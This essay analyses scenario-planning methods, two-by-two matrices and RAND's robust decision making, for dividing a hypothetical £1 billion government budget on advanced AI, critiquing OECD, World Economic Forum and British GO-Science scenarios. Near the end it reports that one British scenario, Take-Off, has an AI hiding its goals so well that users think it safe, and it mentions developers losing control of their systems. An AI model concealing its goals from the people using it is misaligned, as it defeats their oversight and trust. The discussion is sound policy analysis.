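# Robust decision making and two-by-two scenarios in planning for advanced AI

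## Planning for advanced AI when the odds are disputed

Planning for advanced AI means choosing policies now for AI systems that could do much of the intellectual work people do, or do it better. Governments, AI companies and charitable funders all have to do this, and their advisers disagree about how soon such systems will arrive, how dangerous they will be and who will control them. Two methods for planning under such disagreement come from outside AI. In the two-by-two matrix, planners choose two uncertainties, combine the extremes of each, and write a story for each of the four combinations. In robust decision making (RDM), a procedure from the American research institute RAND, analysts run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions, find the conditions under which a policy fails, and revise the policy.

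A government with £1 billion to spend over five years on preparing for advanced AI could fund evaluation capacity, meaning the staff and computers to test new AI models for dangerous abilities. It could also fund safety research, cyber defence, help for workers who lose their jobs to AI, or the diplomats and inspectors needed for international agreements. Each of these is an option, a single policy the government could adopt. A portfolio is a set of options adopted together under one budget. The government has to choose a portfolio rather than judge each option separately, because money spent on helping workers can't be spent on testing models. The options also depend on one another. For example, a treaty limiting dangerous models is of little use if no signatory can tell which models are dangerous.

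The uncertain factors are those that matter to the choice but lie outside the government's control, such as how quickly AI abilities grow, how many jobs are lost, whether rival states cooperate, and whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. The government also needs outcome measures to judge success, such as unemployment, losses from cyberattacks, or deaths in a catastrophe. These measures have to cover a wide range of effects. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance*, the proceedings of a workshop on AI policy, compares the possible scale of AI's effects to that of the steam engine and electricity, and counts the disempowerment of many people among the dangers.

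A future is one specific combination of values for all the uncertain factors. In one future, for example, AI does a tenth of all office work by 2030, two rival states sign a treaty and the cost of mounting a cyberattack halves. Changing any one of those values gives a different future, so five factors with ten possible values each give 100,000 futures. A scenario describes a kind of future. In a two-by-two matrix it is one of the four stories, and in robust decision making (RDM) it is a group of futures in which an option fails.

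### Known odds and deep uncertainty

People can be fairly comfortable making decisions with unknown outcomes when they have some basis for judgement. Pierre Wack's *Scenarios* (1985), a first-hand account of planning at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, describes managers who routinely decided whether to stake $5 million or $50 million on exploratory drilling. They never knew what a well would hold, but they had geological theory, comparisons with similar rock structures and familiar ways to spread the risk. The same managers were at a loss when planners gave them several versions of the world oil market, because they had nothing comparable to guide their judgement.

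The economist Frank Knight drew a similar line in 1921 between risk, where people can put numbers on the odds, and uncertainty, where they cannot. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes went further in RAND's *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), which defined "deep uncertainty", a phrase they took from a talk by the economist Kenneth Arrow about climate policy. They call uncertainty deep when decision makers and their advisers do not know, or do not agree on, how actions lead to outcomes, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them. Any one of these is enough. All three probably apply to the AI budget. Experts dispute whether more testing would stop a dangerous release and how likely a catastrophe is, and ministers will differ over how many lost jobs they would accept to make a catastrophe slightly less likely.

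A small calculation shows why disputed odds do so much damage. The figures below are invented, and give losses in billions of pounds.

| Portfolio | Loss if AI improves gradually | Loss if AI abilities suddenly jump |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly help for workers | 10 | 200 |
| Mostly safety research and cyber defence | 20 | 100 |
| An even split | 14 | 108 |

The standard procedure is to multiply each loss by its probability, add the results, and pick the portfolio with the lowest total. An adviser who puts the chance of a jump at 2% gets 13.8 for the worker-heavy portfolio, 15.9 for the even split and 21.6 for the safety-heavy one, and so recommends the worker-heavy portfolio. An adviser who puts it at 50% gets 105, 61 and 60, and so recommends the safety-heavy one. Both calculations are correct, and more arithmetic will not settle the dispute because the advisers disagree about the probability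 of a jump.

The even split is neither adviser's first choice, but it comes close to the best on both views. It also does fairly well in each future, scoring 4 less than the best portfolio if AI improves gradually and 8 less if abilities jump. Planners call the gap between an option and the best one available in a given future its regret. An option is robust, in the plain sense, if it does acceptably well over a wide range of futures. Analysts measure robustness in several ways, which can give conflicting results. The results also depend on which futures they include in the table. If they added a column for a future in which a hostile state steals the strongest models, the even split might no longer be robust.

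The same difficulty arose in 2007, when the US Congress was debating whether to renew a terrorism insurance law under which the federal government compensates insurers after very large attacks. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) reports that the two agencies had no way to represent uncertainty about what a later Congress would do, so they assumed it would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack. RAND's analysts varied that payment from nothing to the whole loss, along with 16 other factors, and ran their model over thousands of combinations. They found that the law saved taxpayers money over a very wide range of assumptions, and that almost any payment above zero would have reversed the agencies' answer. Congress renewed the law.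 RAND says its analysis played a significant part in the debate, but that is hard for outsiders to check. The reversal is easier to accept because it only requires noticing that the official result depended on one convenient assumption.

### Large losses and sudden breaks

AI also makes the budget harder to set because it brings tail risks, which are very large losses in futures that people think unlikely or cannot put odds on. One example is a pandemic engineered with AI's help. Averaging works badly for tail risks, because a huge loss multiplied by a tiny, disputed probability can come out as almost anything.

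A discontinuity is an abrupt break in a trend, such as a jump in AI capability or a sudden change of policy. People tend to confuse discontinuities with catastrophes, but a break in a trend can be likely or welcome, and a terrible loss can build up slowly without one. Planners need to watch for slow losses in particular. RAND's 2003 report cites research by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showing that people gravitate to stories that turn on one dramatic event, and warns that scenario exercises may therefore neglect problems that emerge gradually. The report warns just as strongly about extrapolation. Most forecasts extend present trends, which is usually the best simple guess, but breaks in those trends are often the main source of dangers and opportunities.

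### Where the two methods came from

Wack was working for Shell's French company when he tried the two-by-two technique that now dominates scenario planning. He knew the scenario work of the American strategist Herman Kahn and wanted to see what it could do for a company. He crossed two obvious uncertainties in France, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the government would loosen an oil regime that favoured national companies, to get four scenarios. Wack's chart labels them "1970 scenarios", while *Exploring the Use of Scenarios* dates them to 1968 and adds that no notes survive to explain the choice of axes. He was disappointed with the result, writing that combining obvious uncertainties produced only "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting strategic solutions".

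Wack's team then did a much more laborious analysis of each oil-producing country's reserves and its ability to spend the revenue. They found that no country had both ample reserves and a strong need for more money, and concluded that a supply disruption was coming, whatever the details. In September 1972 they showed Shell's top managers one family of scenarios built around such a disruption, which they expected in 1975, and another in which the oil kept flowing, designed to show how many unlikely things that would require. The disruption came in the autumn of 1973. It was an enormous discontinuity, but the team had already stopped treating it as uncertain, so for them it was not a tail risk. They had also written two "phantom" scenarios, which delayed the disruption by 5 and 15 years, to measure the regret Shell would feel if it prepared too early. Wack judged the effect of the 1972 presentations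 to be limited, with no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres really acting on what they had learned.

Peter Schwartz, who had also worked on scenarios at Shell, helped to found the consultancy Global Business Network and popularised the matrix in his 1991 book *The Art of the Long View*. In his version, a group ranks the forces around a decision by importance and uncertainty, and the top-ranked forces distinguish the scenarios. *The Current state of scenario development* (2007) records that the matrix became consultants' default and credits Wack with creating it, although he had found it unhelpful and left it behind. Libarynth's *The Schwartz/Global Business Network Approach* describes a process that novice facilitators can run but that tends to produce caricatures of the present. *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method* (Ramirez and Wilkinson, 2014) found that interpretations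 of this "standard" approach vary significantly even within a single school of practice. Defenders can fairly answer that Shell-style scenarios have, in the words of Harvard Business Review (2013), "never really been about predicting the future". But Wack's problem was a different one, and it persists. According to strategy+business, most companies that write scenarios still find it difficult to make real decisions from them.

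Robust decision making (RDM) began with dissatisfaction with computer models. Bankes (1992), in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, a note for the US Army, told a satirical story about officials who build the ultimate combat simulation. It grows to several million lines of code, nobody can explain its results, and the project collapses, but work on a successor starts at once. Bankes argued that the officials had mistaken one kind of model for another. Engineers can check some models against experiments and then use them to predict. Nobody can do that with a model of a future war, so running one is only a computational experiment, which shows what follows from a set of assumptions. Analysts who accept this have no reason to stay with one model or one set of inputs. Bankes (1993), in *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis*, brought this approach, called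 exploratory modelling, to a wider audience. He cautioned that analysts cannot try every plausible model, and that they have to establish from outside the model that its surprising results matter in the world.

The 2003 RAND book turned exploratory modelling into a way of choosing policies. It recommended considering large sets of futures rather than a handful, and choosing strategies that are robust rather than optimal and that adapt as information arrives. The team tried this on global sustainable development, using a simple model called Wonderland. After rejecting several candidates, they arrived at a policy that sets ten-year environmental milestones and adjusts its efforts each year, within cost limits. They scored it under four value systems, then tested it against surprises invented by colleagues standing in for the interested parties. The book states that the analysis was not detailed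 enough to act on.

They also argued that scenario planning fell short because any small number of stories is an arbitrary selection from a complex future, and because the method has no systematic way to compare one policy with another. Wack's experience at Shell supports the criticism about comparing policies. RAND's position on arbitrary selection is weaker than it looks, because every model leaves things out too. The book describes the case of World3, the model behind the 1972 study *The Limits to Growth*, which critics attacked for omitting the effect of prices on scarce resources. Running World3 a thousand times would not have corrected that omission.

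### The case for these methods now

Lempert has since argued that the pace of change makes forecasting a poor basis for expert advice. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) starts from seventy-five years of extraordinary growth in human activity and its effects on the planet, and concludes that some transformation of society is now inevitable. Lempert argues that experts will be surprised like everyone else in such a period, so advice that rests on predictions can undermine trust and get in the way of good decisions. He recommends using many models, continuing to learn, and working out robust policies together with the people who must live with them. An essay later that year, *How Do You Give Expert Advice in Transformational Times?* (Lempert, 2025), argues that experts should stop asking what will happen and instead help identify policies that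 turn out well "no matter what the future brings".

The essay is mainly about climate change, with disruptive new technologies among the background pressures, and only part of its argument applies to AI. Its point about prediction applies easily, because a government whose advisers put the chance of a jump at 2% and at 50% has no forecast to act on. The method it proposes is harder to apply because it needs models that connect spending to outcomes. Climate analysts can build on physics, but nobody has an equally settled account of how £200 million of safety research changes the chance of a disaster. "No matter what the future brings" is also a stronger claim than the 2003 book made. The book ended its demonstration by describing the few futures in which the recommended policy would be inadequate, and the bet policymakers would be making if they ignored them.

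For the government with £1 billion, the choice between the matrix and RDM comes down to three tests.

To handle tail risks, a planning method has to include the worst futures even when most participants think them unlikely, and give some idea of how much each portfolio would lose in them. Both two-by-two scenarios and robust decision making can miss a catastrophe, the first because nobody put it on an axis and the second because the model has no equation for it, even over a thousand runs.

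The method has to make planners consider an abrupt break in AI abilities or in politics, as well as faster and slower versions of the present trend, and ask which of their policies would still work after such a break.

All five options are sensible, but the government's budget is too small to do all of them properly, so the planning method has to help it divide the money. The method must let the government compare whole packages under the same budget, see what it gives up when it moves £100 million from retraining to cyber defence, and separate the spending that must start now from the spending that can wait.

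## How to build a two-by-two scenario matrix for AI

Most groups that build a two-by-two matrix follow a workshop procedure called "intuitive logics", because participants work out causes by judgement instead of with a computer model. Wright, Bradfield and Cairns, in *Evaluation of some of the recent enhancements of the "Intuitive Logics" method*, divide it into eight stages. The last stage produces four written stories, and planners then test their options against them. The government with £1 billion to spend on preparing for advanced AI could go through the stages as follows.

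### Choosing the axes

The group begins by setting a question and a time horizon. "How should we divide £1 billion over five years among testing, safety research, cyber defence, help for workers and international agreements?" is a better question than "How should we prepare for advanced AI?" because it limits discussion to factors that would affect the division. A treaty or a trained team of inspectors would last longer than five years, so the group might look ahead to 2035.

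Participants then write down driving forces, which are anything that could affect the outcome, working alone before they compare notes. In an example from Wright and colleagues, one note reads "Degree of central government support for local government initiative", and another is numbered 124, which gives some idea of how many a group can produce. The wording is neutral, so the answer could turn out high or low. For AI, the notes might include the cost of training a leading model, the strictness of American export controls on chips, the willingness of rival states to admit inspectors, and the rate at which AI speeds up AI research. A note that said "AI destroys jobs" would assume an outcome before the group had discussed it.

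The next step is to sort the notes into clusters of factors that influence one another. Wright and colleagues show a cluster on the growth of inner-city housing, made up of interest rates, zoning, the supply of cheap land and developers' confidence. The AI notes might fall into five clusters, though some notes fit in two. For example, export controls on chips affect both how many companies can build leading models and how hostile the US and China are to each other. This overlap causes problems later.

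For each cluster, the group agrees on two outcomes that are extreme but plausible at the planning horizon, then scores the cluster for impact and uncertainty. The scores below are invented and use a scale from 1 to 5.

| Cluster | One extreme in 2035 | Opposite extreme in 2035 | Impact | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress | AI outperforms the best human experts in every field | AI still needs people to direct and check most of its work | 5 | 5 |
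| Rivalry between states | The US and China race, with no shared rules | Both accept limits on AI and let inspectors in | 5 | 4 |
| Concentration of developers | Two companies own all the leading models | Dozens of groups have leading models, and anyone can download some of them | 4 | 4 |
| Job losses | Unemployment triples | Unemployment stays where it is | 4 | 3 |
| Attack against defence | Attackers with AI get through most cyber defences | AI helps defenders at least as much as attackers | 5 | 2 |

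The clusters with high scores in both columns are the critical uncertainties. A guide from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) recommends this kind of scoring, with certainty judged partly by how much team members agree. That works well for the speed of AI progress, where disagreement is easy to find, but badly for the last row. If everyone in the room thinks that cyber defenders will keep up, the factor gets a 2 for uncertainty and drops out, although a wrong guess about it could be disastrous. The simplest remedy is to invite someone who disagrees.

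Speed of progress and rivalry between states have the highest scores, so they become the axes. The group then has to check that all four corners could happen. UNDP says the two drivers must be independent, and *Advancing a responsible future quantum internet* (2025), a Dutch exercise that used the same kind of matrix, says the axes must be uncorrelated. Taken literally, this rule would exclude most interesting pairs. A race between the US and China would probably speed up AI research, for example, so speed and rivalry are correlated. A looser test is whether the group can find a believable route to every corner. Fast progress under a strict treaty is the hardest corner to reach, since limits on AI ought to slow it down. It becomes believable if the breakthrough comes first and frightens both governments into signing.

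*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes a program that automates scenario planning. The program started from relations among six countries in January 2021 and allowed up to five events. The 15 pairs of countries could produce 32,768 combinations of war and peace, and the program found sequences of events leading to 8 of them. The three wars that broke out among these countries by January 2026 all appeared among those 8 combinations. The limit of five events explains part of the reduction, but most lists of combinations probably shrink a good deal when someone has to explain how each one would come about.

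Groups often miss correlations between axes because each axis looks sensible by itself. *Scenarios: facilitation worksheet* (2024), which the British government publishes for its officials, uses a pandemic matrix as its example. One axis runs from cross-border collaboration to nationalism. The other runs from a short pandemic with decisive responses and quick vaccines to a long one with disorganised responses and slow vaccines. Countries that collaborate would probably get vaccines sooner, so two of the four corners are hard to fill with plausible scenarios. The second axis also combines at least three factors.

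UNDP's own example for AI has the same defect. Its suggested axis runs from "Rapid, equitable adoption" to "Slow, uneven adoption", which leaves out rapid adoption that benefits only a few people, the outcome many critics of AI fear most. Putting speed and fairness on separate axes would fix this.

People usually notice an empty corner when the scenario they write for it is contrived or repeats a neighboring one. Defenders of the method can reply that the mistake is easy to correct. The British workshop takes three hours and twenty minutes, and a group that finds an empty corner can redraw the matrix the same afternoon. Participants choose the axes by vote in groups of four to eight. The three hours and twenty minutes don't include an earlier workshop to collect the driving forces or the time to write up the results. Abdelwahed and colleagues consider the whole exercise too laborious to repeat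 each time conditions change, which matters for AI because it changes so quickly.

### Writing the stories and testing the options

The group now lists what each of the four worlds would be like, then splits up to write the stories, giving the main events in order and explaining why each happened. The factors that missed the cut for the axes come back at this point as details. The British worksheet advises against giving a positive name to the corner the group prefers. For the AI budget, the four stories might be these:

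- **Breakneck** (fast progress, rivalry). In 2028 AI systems take over most of the work of designing their successors. The US and China put their leading developers under military protection and stop sharing safety findings. In 2030 a company skips its final tests to keep a government contract, thieves copy the model, and hospitals in a dozen countries lose their computer systems for weeks.
- **Convoy** (fast progress, agreement). The same breakthrough causes an early accident, and both governments sign a treaty in 2029. Inspectors visit the largest computing centres. Companies automate most office work within four years.
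- **Standoff** (slow progress, rivalry). AI improves gradually while states fight over chips and use ordinary AI tools for spying and sabotage.
- **Long Haul** (slow progress, agreement). Common standards spread, jobs change slowly, and governments lose interest in testing because nothing has gone wrong.

Scenarios tend to explain events less well than they describe them. Derbyshire and Wright (2017), in *Augmenting the Intuitive Logics scenario planning method*, argue that in practice the procedure concentrates too much on what Aristotelians call the efficient cause, the event or person that sets a change going. They recommend using Aristotle's wider account of causation, which also covers what a thing is made of (material cause), how its parts are arranged (formal cause) and what purpose it serves (final cause).

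In Breakneck, the efficient cause of the hospital failures is the theft of an AI model. The material cause is that the model is a file, which a thief can copy without removing the original. The formal cause is a contracting system that pays for speed and gives nobody the authority to stop a release. The final cause is each government's aim of not coming second. A group advising a government on its testing budget will recommend better security if it stops at the theft. If it goes on to the formal cause, it will want testers with legal power to delay a release, because the same contracts could cause some other accident even if every thief were caught.

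History is another source of causes. Bradfield, Derbyshire and Wright (2016), in *The Critical Role of History in Scenario Thinking*, recommend that groups study past turning points for clues to the kinds of causes that operate in a given setting. Someone writing Convoy might look at how the US and the Soviet Union came to sign the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. Bradfield and colleagues also warn that a group can rely too heavily on the past, since some important events have no precedent. Advanced AI could easily be one of them.

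Wright and colleagues see a more general weakness in stories that run forwards from the present. People build these stories from familiar causes and issues already in the news, so they are plausible but not very surprising. Their remedy is "backwards logic", in which a group starts with an objective and imagines an extreme failure or success. For a government that wants to protect lives, the failure might be 100,000 deaths from an engineered disease. The group works back to what could have caused it, then asks whether the outcome could plausibly be worse. If they decide it couldn't, they have to write down why.

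After finishing the stories, the planners draw a second table, with the options in rows and the scenarios in columns. The scores in this table are also invented and range from 0 (useless) to 3 (very useful).

| Option | Breakneck | Convoy | Standoff | Long Haul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing AI models | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safety research | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Cyber defence | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Help for workers | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
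| Diplomats and inspectors | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Adding up the rows puts cyber defence first with 9 and diplomats and inspectors last with 6. Wright and colleagues describe a more careful version, in which planners rank every pairing of a strategy with a scenario on each objective and provisionally choose the strategy with the best total. Adding up ranks has two problems. It gives the four stories equal weight, even though the advisers could not settle how likely each one is. Ranks also don't show the size of a loss, so a mild disappointment and a catastrophe can be only one place apart.

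The separate scores are more informative. Diplomats and inspectors are useless in Breakneck, so the group should ask whether a cheaper option, such as a permanent line of contact between safety officials, would still help there. The technique can show only that a policy does acceptably in four environments that one group of people thought of. *Scenario Building*, by the futures consultancy Futuribles, therefore goes too far when it says the technique "ensures" that a policy is robust in a range of environments.

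### What two published AI matrices leave out

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, prepared four scenarios on the global governance of AI for a meeting of its Global Strategy Group in October 2024 (OECD, 2024). The two axes are "safety and responsibility" and "inclusion and access". The OECD describes one scenario as ideal, two as suboptimal and one as the worst case.

Planners call this a good-versus-bad diagonal. Everyone wants the same corner, so the stories do little to test anyone's preferred policy. The axes are also priorities that governments choose, but a matrix for testing options needs uncertainties outside the government's control. Planners who used such a matrix for the £1 billion budget would mainly conclude that they should spend more on everything.

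The two suboptimal corners, safe AI for a few countries and unsafe AI for all countries, are more useful because they pose a real choice. To get more from the ideal corner, a facilitator can ask who would lose in that world. The matrix also suited the meeting where it was used. According to the OECD, the first part of the day-and-a-half meeting brought together members, non-members, business representatives and trade unions, with a focus on developing economies. People with such different backgrounds need a few common terms before they can argue productively, and two plain axes provide them.

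The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) is a better example. One axis is the pace of AI advancement up to 2030, exponential or incremental. The other is workers' readiness for AI, widespread or limited.

| | Limited readiness | Widespread readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential AI progress | The Age of Displacement | Supercharged Progress |
| Incremental AI progress | Stalled Progress | Co-Pilot Economy |

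In this matrix, the speed of AI progress alone does not determine what happens to jobs. In both scenarios with exponential progress, productivity rises enormously and many occupations disappear. In Supercharged Progress, new occupations grow quickly and some countries avoid mass unemployment. In The Age of Displacement, technology takes over more than half of all work tasks and welfare systems fail to cope. The problem of scenarios dividing into good and bad is milder here than in the OECD's set, since wages plummet in most sectors even in Supercharged Progress.

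The two scenarios also differ in a third factor, the concentration of developers, which is on neither axis. In The Age of Displacement, a handful of companies as powerful as states control the leading models and set the price of automation. In Supercharged Progress, competition from open-source models keeps AI agents cheap. Readers therefore cannot tell how much of the damage comes from market power and how much from the difference in skills. A government could retrain its whole workforce and still face a few companies that take most of the gains.

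Rivalry over AI appears only as a risk in the Co-Pilot Economy, and weakening control over AI agents appears only as a risk in the exponential stories. The matrix is a good test for one of the five options in the budget, help for workers, but gives little guidance on the other four. Schultz, Crews and Lum (2012), in *Scenarios: A Hero's Journey across Turbulent Systems*, object to the axes approach on this ground, calling it "essentially binary" because it derives four worlds from only two drivers.

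The World Economic Forum's matrix, which has workforce readiness as an axis, is a partly circular test of a national government's policies for helping workers. Ramirez, Mukherjee and colleagues (2015), in *Scenarios as a scholarly methodology to produce "interesting research"*, say that scenarios should describe what happens to a decision maker regardless of its own actions. Workforce readiness fits that description for a single company, and the World Economic Forum wrote mainly for companies' chief strategy officers. But a national government pays for schools and retraining, so readiness is largely a result of the policy it is trying to test. A group that borrows a published matrix needs to check for this problem, and the usual sign is an axis that resembles an item in its own budget.

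It would also be hard to tell which of the four worlds was arriving. The World Economic Forum lists indicators for each story but notes that no standard global measure of AI skills exists, so one axis has no data. It measures the pace of AI with a test of questions that mix text and images. The top five models already averaged 84.2 out of 100 on that test, so the score could barely rise even if AI advanced exponentially.

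The report ends with nine "no-regret" strategies that are supposed to help in any of the four worlds. One of them is "Start small, build fast, scale what works". It is hard to imagine a world in which that would be bad advice, so checking it against the four worlds doesn't really test it.

The defence of the matrix is that it had to be simple enough for executives who disagree about AI to learn its four worlds in a few minutes and remember them. A third axis would double the number of scenarios to eight, more than most people can hold in mind. Planners who want more factors usually drop the two-by-two format. The British government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, from GO-Science, combines six critical uncertainties into five scenarios.

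### Grid or frames

Several of these faults come from how planners use the matrix, and Ramirez and Wilkinson distinguish two ways of using it. In the grid reading, planners choose the axes first and derive the stories from them, as in the procedure above. In the frames reading, they write the stories first and then add axes to show how the stories differ.

Suppose the government starts by interviewing people. A competition official worries that one AI company will slowly become more powerful than the state. A union leader expects thousands of ordinary firms to stop hiring beginners, until nobody can get a first job. A security adviser describes an attack by criminals using a model that anyone can download. These stories differ in whether a few organisations or many control powerful AI, and in whether the harm arrives gradually or suddenly. The company's rise and the loss of first jobs are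 both gradual, but control is concentrated in the first and widespread in the second. The criminal attack is sudden, and control is widespread.

The remaining corner is sudden harm from AI that only a few organisations control, such as a leading developer losing control of its own system or a government seizing one. Neither possibility came up in the three interviews. The scoring exercise would probably not have produced these axes, because nobody would have listed the suddenness of harm, a feature of outcomes, as a driving force.

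The frames reading is therefore good for finding stories that a group's usual categories exclude, and for getting people to see a problem from somebody else's position. However, it depends heavily on who gets interviewed, and it is harder to check. *Strategic reframing as a multi-level process enabled with scenario research* describes a frame as keeping some elements in view while hiding others, and an outsider cannot easily tell what a set of four frames has hidden. A grid is easier to inspect because anyone can look up the scores, dispute a 2 and see what would change if it were a 5. It also lets newcomers contribute, since they can suggest a driving force without a whole theory of the future. Ramirez and colleagues similarly say that starting from axes gives a structure that people outside the process can understand, while building scenarios up from events often leaves the contrasts less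 clear.

In practice the two can mix. Ramirez and colleagues describe a study of the future of shops in India that started from axes, but the researchers took the scenarios back to business people, officials and academics in successive workshops and refined the critical uncertainties as they went, settling on regulation and consumer behaviour. The scenarios led to a hybrid in which modern and traditional shops both survive, whereas many in the public debate had assumed that modern shops would wipe out traditional ones. The researchers were assessing their own project, so their verdict deserves some caution. The work took more than two years, and they found it expensive because they let participants attend free.

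A government that has to set its AI budget within a few months would not have time for that. It could instead build a grid in an afternoon, ask the participants which plausible futures did not fit on it, and start a second workshop from those futures.

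## Using more than two axes: the British and European AI scenarios

A two-by-two matrix has room for only two uncertainties, so the group planning the £1 billion AI budget left three of its five clusters off the axes. Two of the most thorough sets of AI scenarios start from more factors. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) used five in 2023 and six in 2026, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, used nine. Each ended up with five scenarios, which lost much of what the extra factors had added.

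### From 32 combinations to five stories

Both groups used morphological analysis, which means listing every combination of several factors and striking out the ones that seem inconsistent. Planners give each factor a few possible values, then compare the values two at a time, because a contradictory pair rules out every combination that contains it. Five factors with two values each make 32 combinations. There are 10 pairs of factors and four pairs of values for each, so planners make 40 judgements, and each pair of values they strike out removes 8 combinations. The method is fast, but wrongly striking out one pair removes a quarter of the combinations before anyone has written the story that might have exposed the mistake.

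The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) prepared its first set of AI scenarios quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, with advice from more than 70 experts. According to its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), the team listed 27 smaller uncertainties and grouped them into five critical ones: how capable AI is, who owns it and has access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how far countries cooperate. For each critical uncertainty, the team wrote two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. It admitted that these were "unrealistically binary" and put the detail back when it wrote the scenario narratives.

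The team compared every outcome with every other, which cut the 32 combinations to 13. Experts then voted, and the team kept five that it considered diverse and interesting enough. Its description of the method doesn't name the 19 combinations it struck out or the eight that lost the vote, so outsiders can't tell whether a combination was dropped because it was incoherent or because the voters found it uninteresting. A future that voters found uninteresting can still be harmful.

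None of the five scenarios includes strong global cooperation. On a scale from 1 to 5, none scores above 3 for it, and the only 3 belongs to the scenario in which AI disappoints. The Government Office for Science deliberately left out largely favourable futures, because most of its experts thought good outcomes would need new policies and it wanted scenarios without them. But a future with more cooperation could still be unfavourable, since countries can sign a treaty and then cheat on it. A government deciding whether to pay for inspectors needs a scenario that includes such a treaty.

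### What the sixth factor added

The June 2026 update fills that gap. In a new scenario called Augmented Growth, allies agree on safety standards, struggle to confirm that everyone is complying, and suspect some countries of cheating. GO-Science otherwise kept its factors, though it renamed some, and added labour displacement as a sixth. Displacement had previously been part of the adoption factor, which mixed up how widely people use AI with how AI affects their jobs. The scores are as follows.

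| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The ends of each scale are the lowest and highest outcomes that GO-Science considered plausible for 2030. Even a capability score of 1 means AI substantially more capable than the systems of 2026, so progress doesn't stop in any of the scenarios.

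Separating displacement from adoption was useful because a single axis for "use of AI" could not have distinguished Augmented Growth from Take-Off. Both score 4 for adoption, but workers fare very differently. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people checking AI's work, most firms use AI to produce more instead of cutting staff, and unemployment stays stable. In Take-Off, the economy grows rapidly, but only half of the people whom AI replaces find new work.

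The extra factors also show how an option would affect the rest of the budget. In Transformation Economy, two American companies own the leading systems, British unemployment reaches recession levels, and much of the profit goes abroad. Tax revenue falls while welfare spending rises. The government would therefore have the least money when helping workers cost the most, which is a good reason to set up a retraining scheme early or at least to plan how to pay for one.

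### Five points on a very large grid

Six factors with five levels each give 15,625 (5⁶) possible futures, and GO-Science describes five of them. That comparison is a little unfair, because many of the 15,625 make no sense and a future with a 4 for adoption may be hard to distinguish from one with a 5. But even if each story also stood for every future within one step of it on all six scales, the five stories would cover only 1,220 futures, about 8% of the grid.

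The five British scenarios leave out some important futures. Capability reaches 5 only in Take-Off, where security and cooperation are both 1. Two of the 2023 scenarios had a capability of 5, with safety scores of 1 and 4. GO-Science merged them because their themes overlapped, and the safer version disappeared. The British set also has no close counterpart to the Convoy corner of the £1 billion budget matrix, which combines fast progress with an international agreement. Planners using a two-by-two matrix have to write a story for every corner, or at least admit that they can't, whereas a group that picks five combinations out of thousands can skip a corner without noticing.

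Probably no one could rule out this corner as incoherent. In its notes on how the factors affect one another, GO-Science writes that highly capable AI could drive an arms race but could also mobilise cooperation. It also suggests that employers will give insecure systems less autonomy, so those systems will replace fewer workers. A strict comparison of pairs might therefore have excluded Take-Off, which combines the lowest security with the highest displacement. The story makes this pair believable by having the AI hide its goals so skilfully that the people using it think it is safe.

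Adding more factors does not show what each one does, because any two of the five scenarios differ on at least five of the six scales. These differences make the stories vivid and easy to tell apart, but they hide the effect of any single factor. Job losses are much worse in Transformation Economy than in Augmented Growth, although capability is the same in both. Access is also narrower, adoption is higher and cooperation has collapsed, so a minister cannot tell which of these to work on. The World Economic Forum's matrix had the same problem with workers' skills and market power. Isolating a factor's effect would require pairs of scenarios that differ only in that factor, and a set of five cannot include many such pairs.

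### No odds and no British policy

GO-Science declined to estimate how likely each scenario is, arguing that collecting more data or calculating probabilities cannot settle this kind of uncertainty. The Centre for Future Generations considered giving likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to take each possibility seriously. That concern is reasonable, since an official who sees "60%" beside one scenario may not finish reading the others. But GO-Science's report still implies a judgement about likelihood. One of its key findings is that a few companies are expected to keep dominating the most advanced AI up to 2030, whereas in its Open Frontier scenario many companies and countries compete at that level. Readers can infer that GO-Science considers Open Frontier less likely than the other scenarios, and it would have been more useful to say so plainly.

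The scenarios also leave out any new action by the British government, so that officials can add a policy to each one and ask what changes. This is sensible for a test, and it avoids the circularity in the World Economic Forum's matrix, but GO-Science conceded in 2023 that it was implausible for the government to do nothing until 2030. The 2026 set also includes some British action. In Augmented Growth, the countries that set common standards include the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance to which Britain belongs, so a British official using that scenario to test the value of diplomacy would be starting from a world where some of it had already succeeded.

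GO-Science's 2023 team also warned that it might have missed evidence and perspectives because it worked quickly, and that parts of its work might soon be out of date. In 2026, GO-Science added that the factors don't directly cover social effects such as loneliness or the quality of jobs, and that computing power and energy may constrain AI in many futures. Public trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption, especially if distrust led governments to intervene, but such intervention is outside the scope of the work.

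The most consequential limitation is the assumption that more capable AI will be used more. GO-Science notes that use could lag behind capability if access is restricted or if laws and habits get in the way, and that fewer people would then lose their jobs. In the table, every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of at least 4. If AI were very capable but most firms avoided it, the budget would change a good deal. The government would still need safety research and cyber defence, because a few users can do great harm, but it could spend less on workers.

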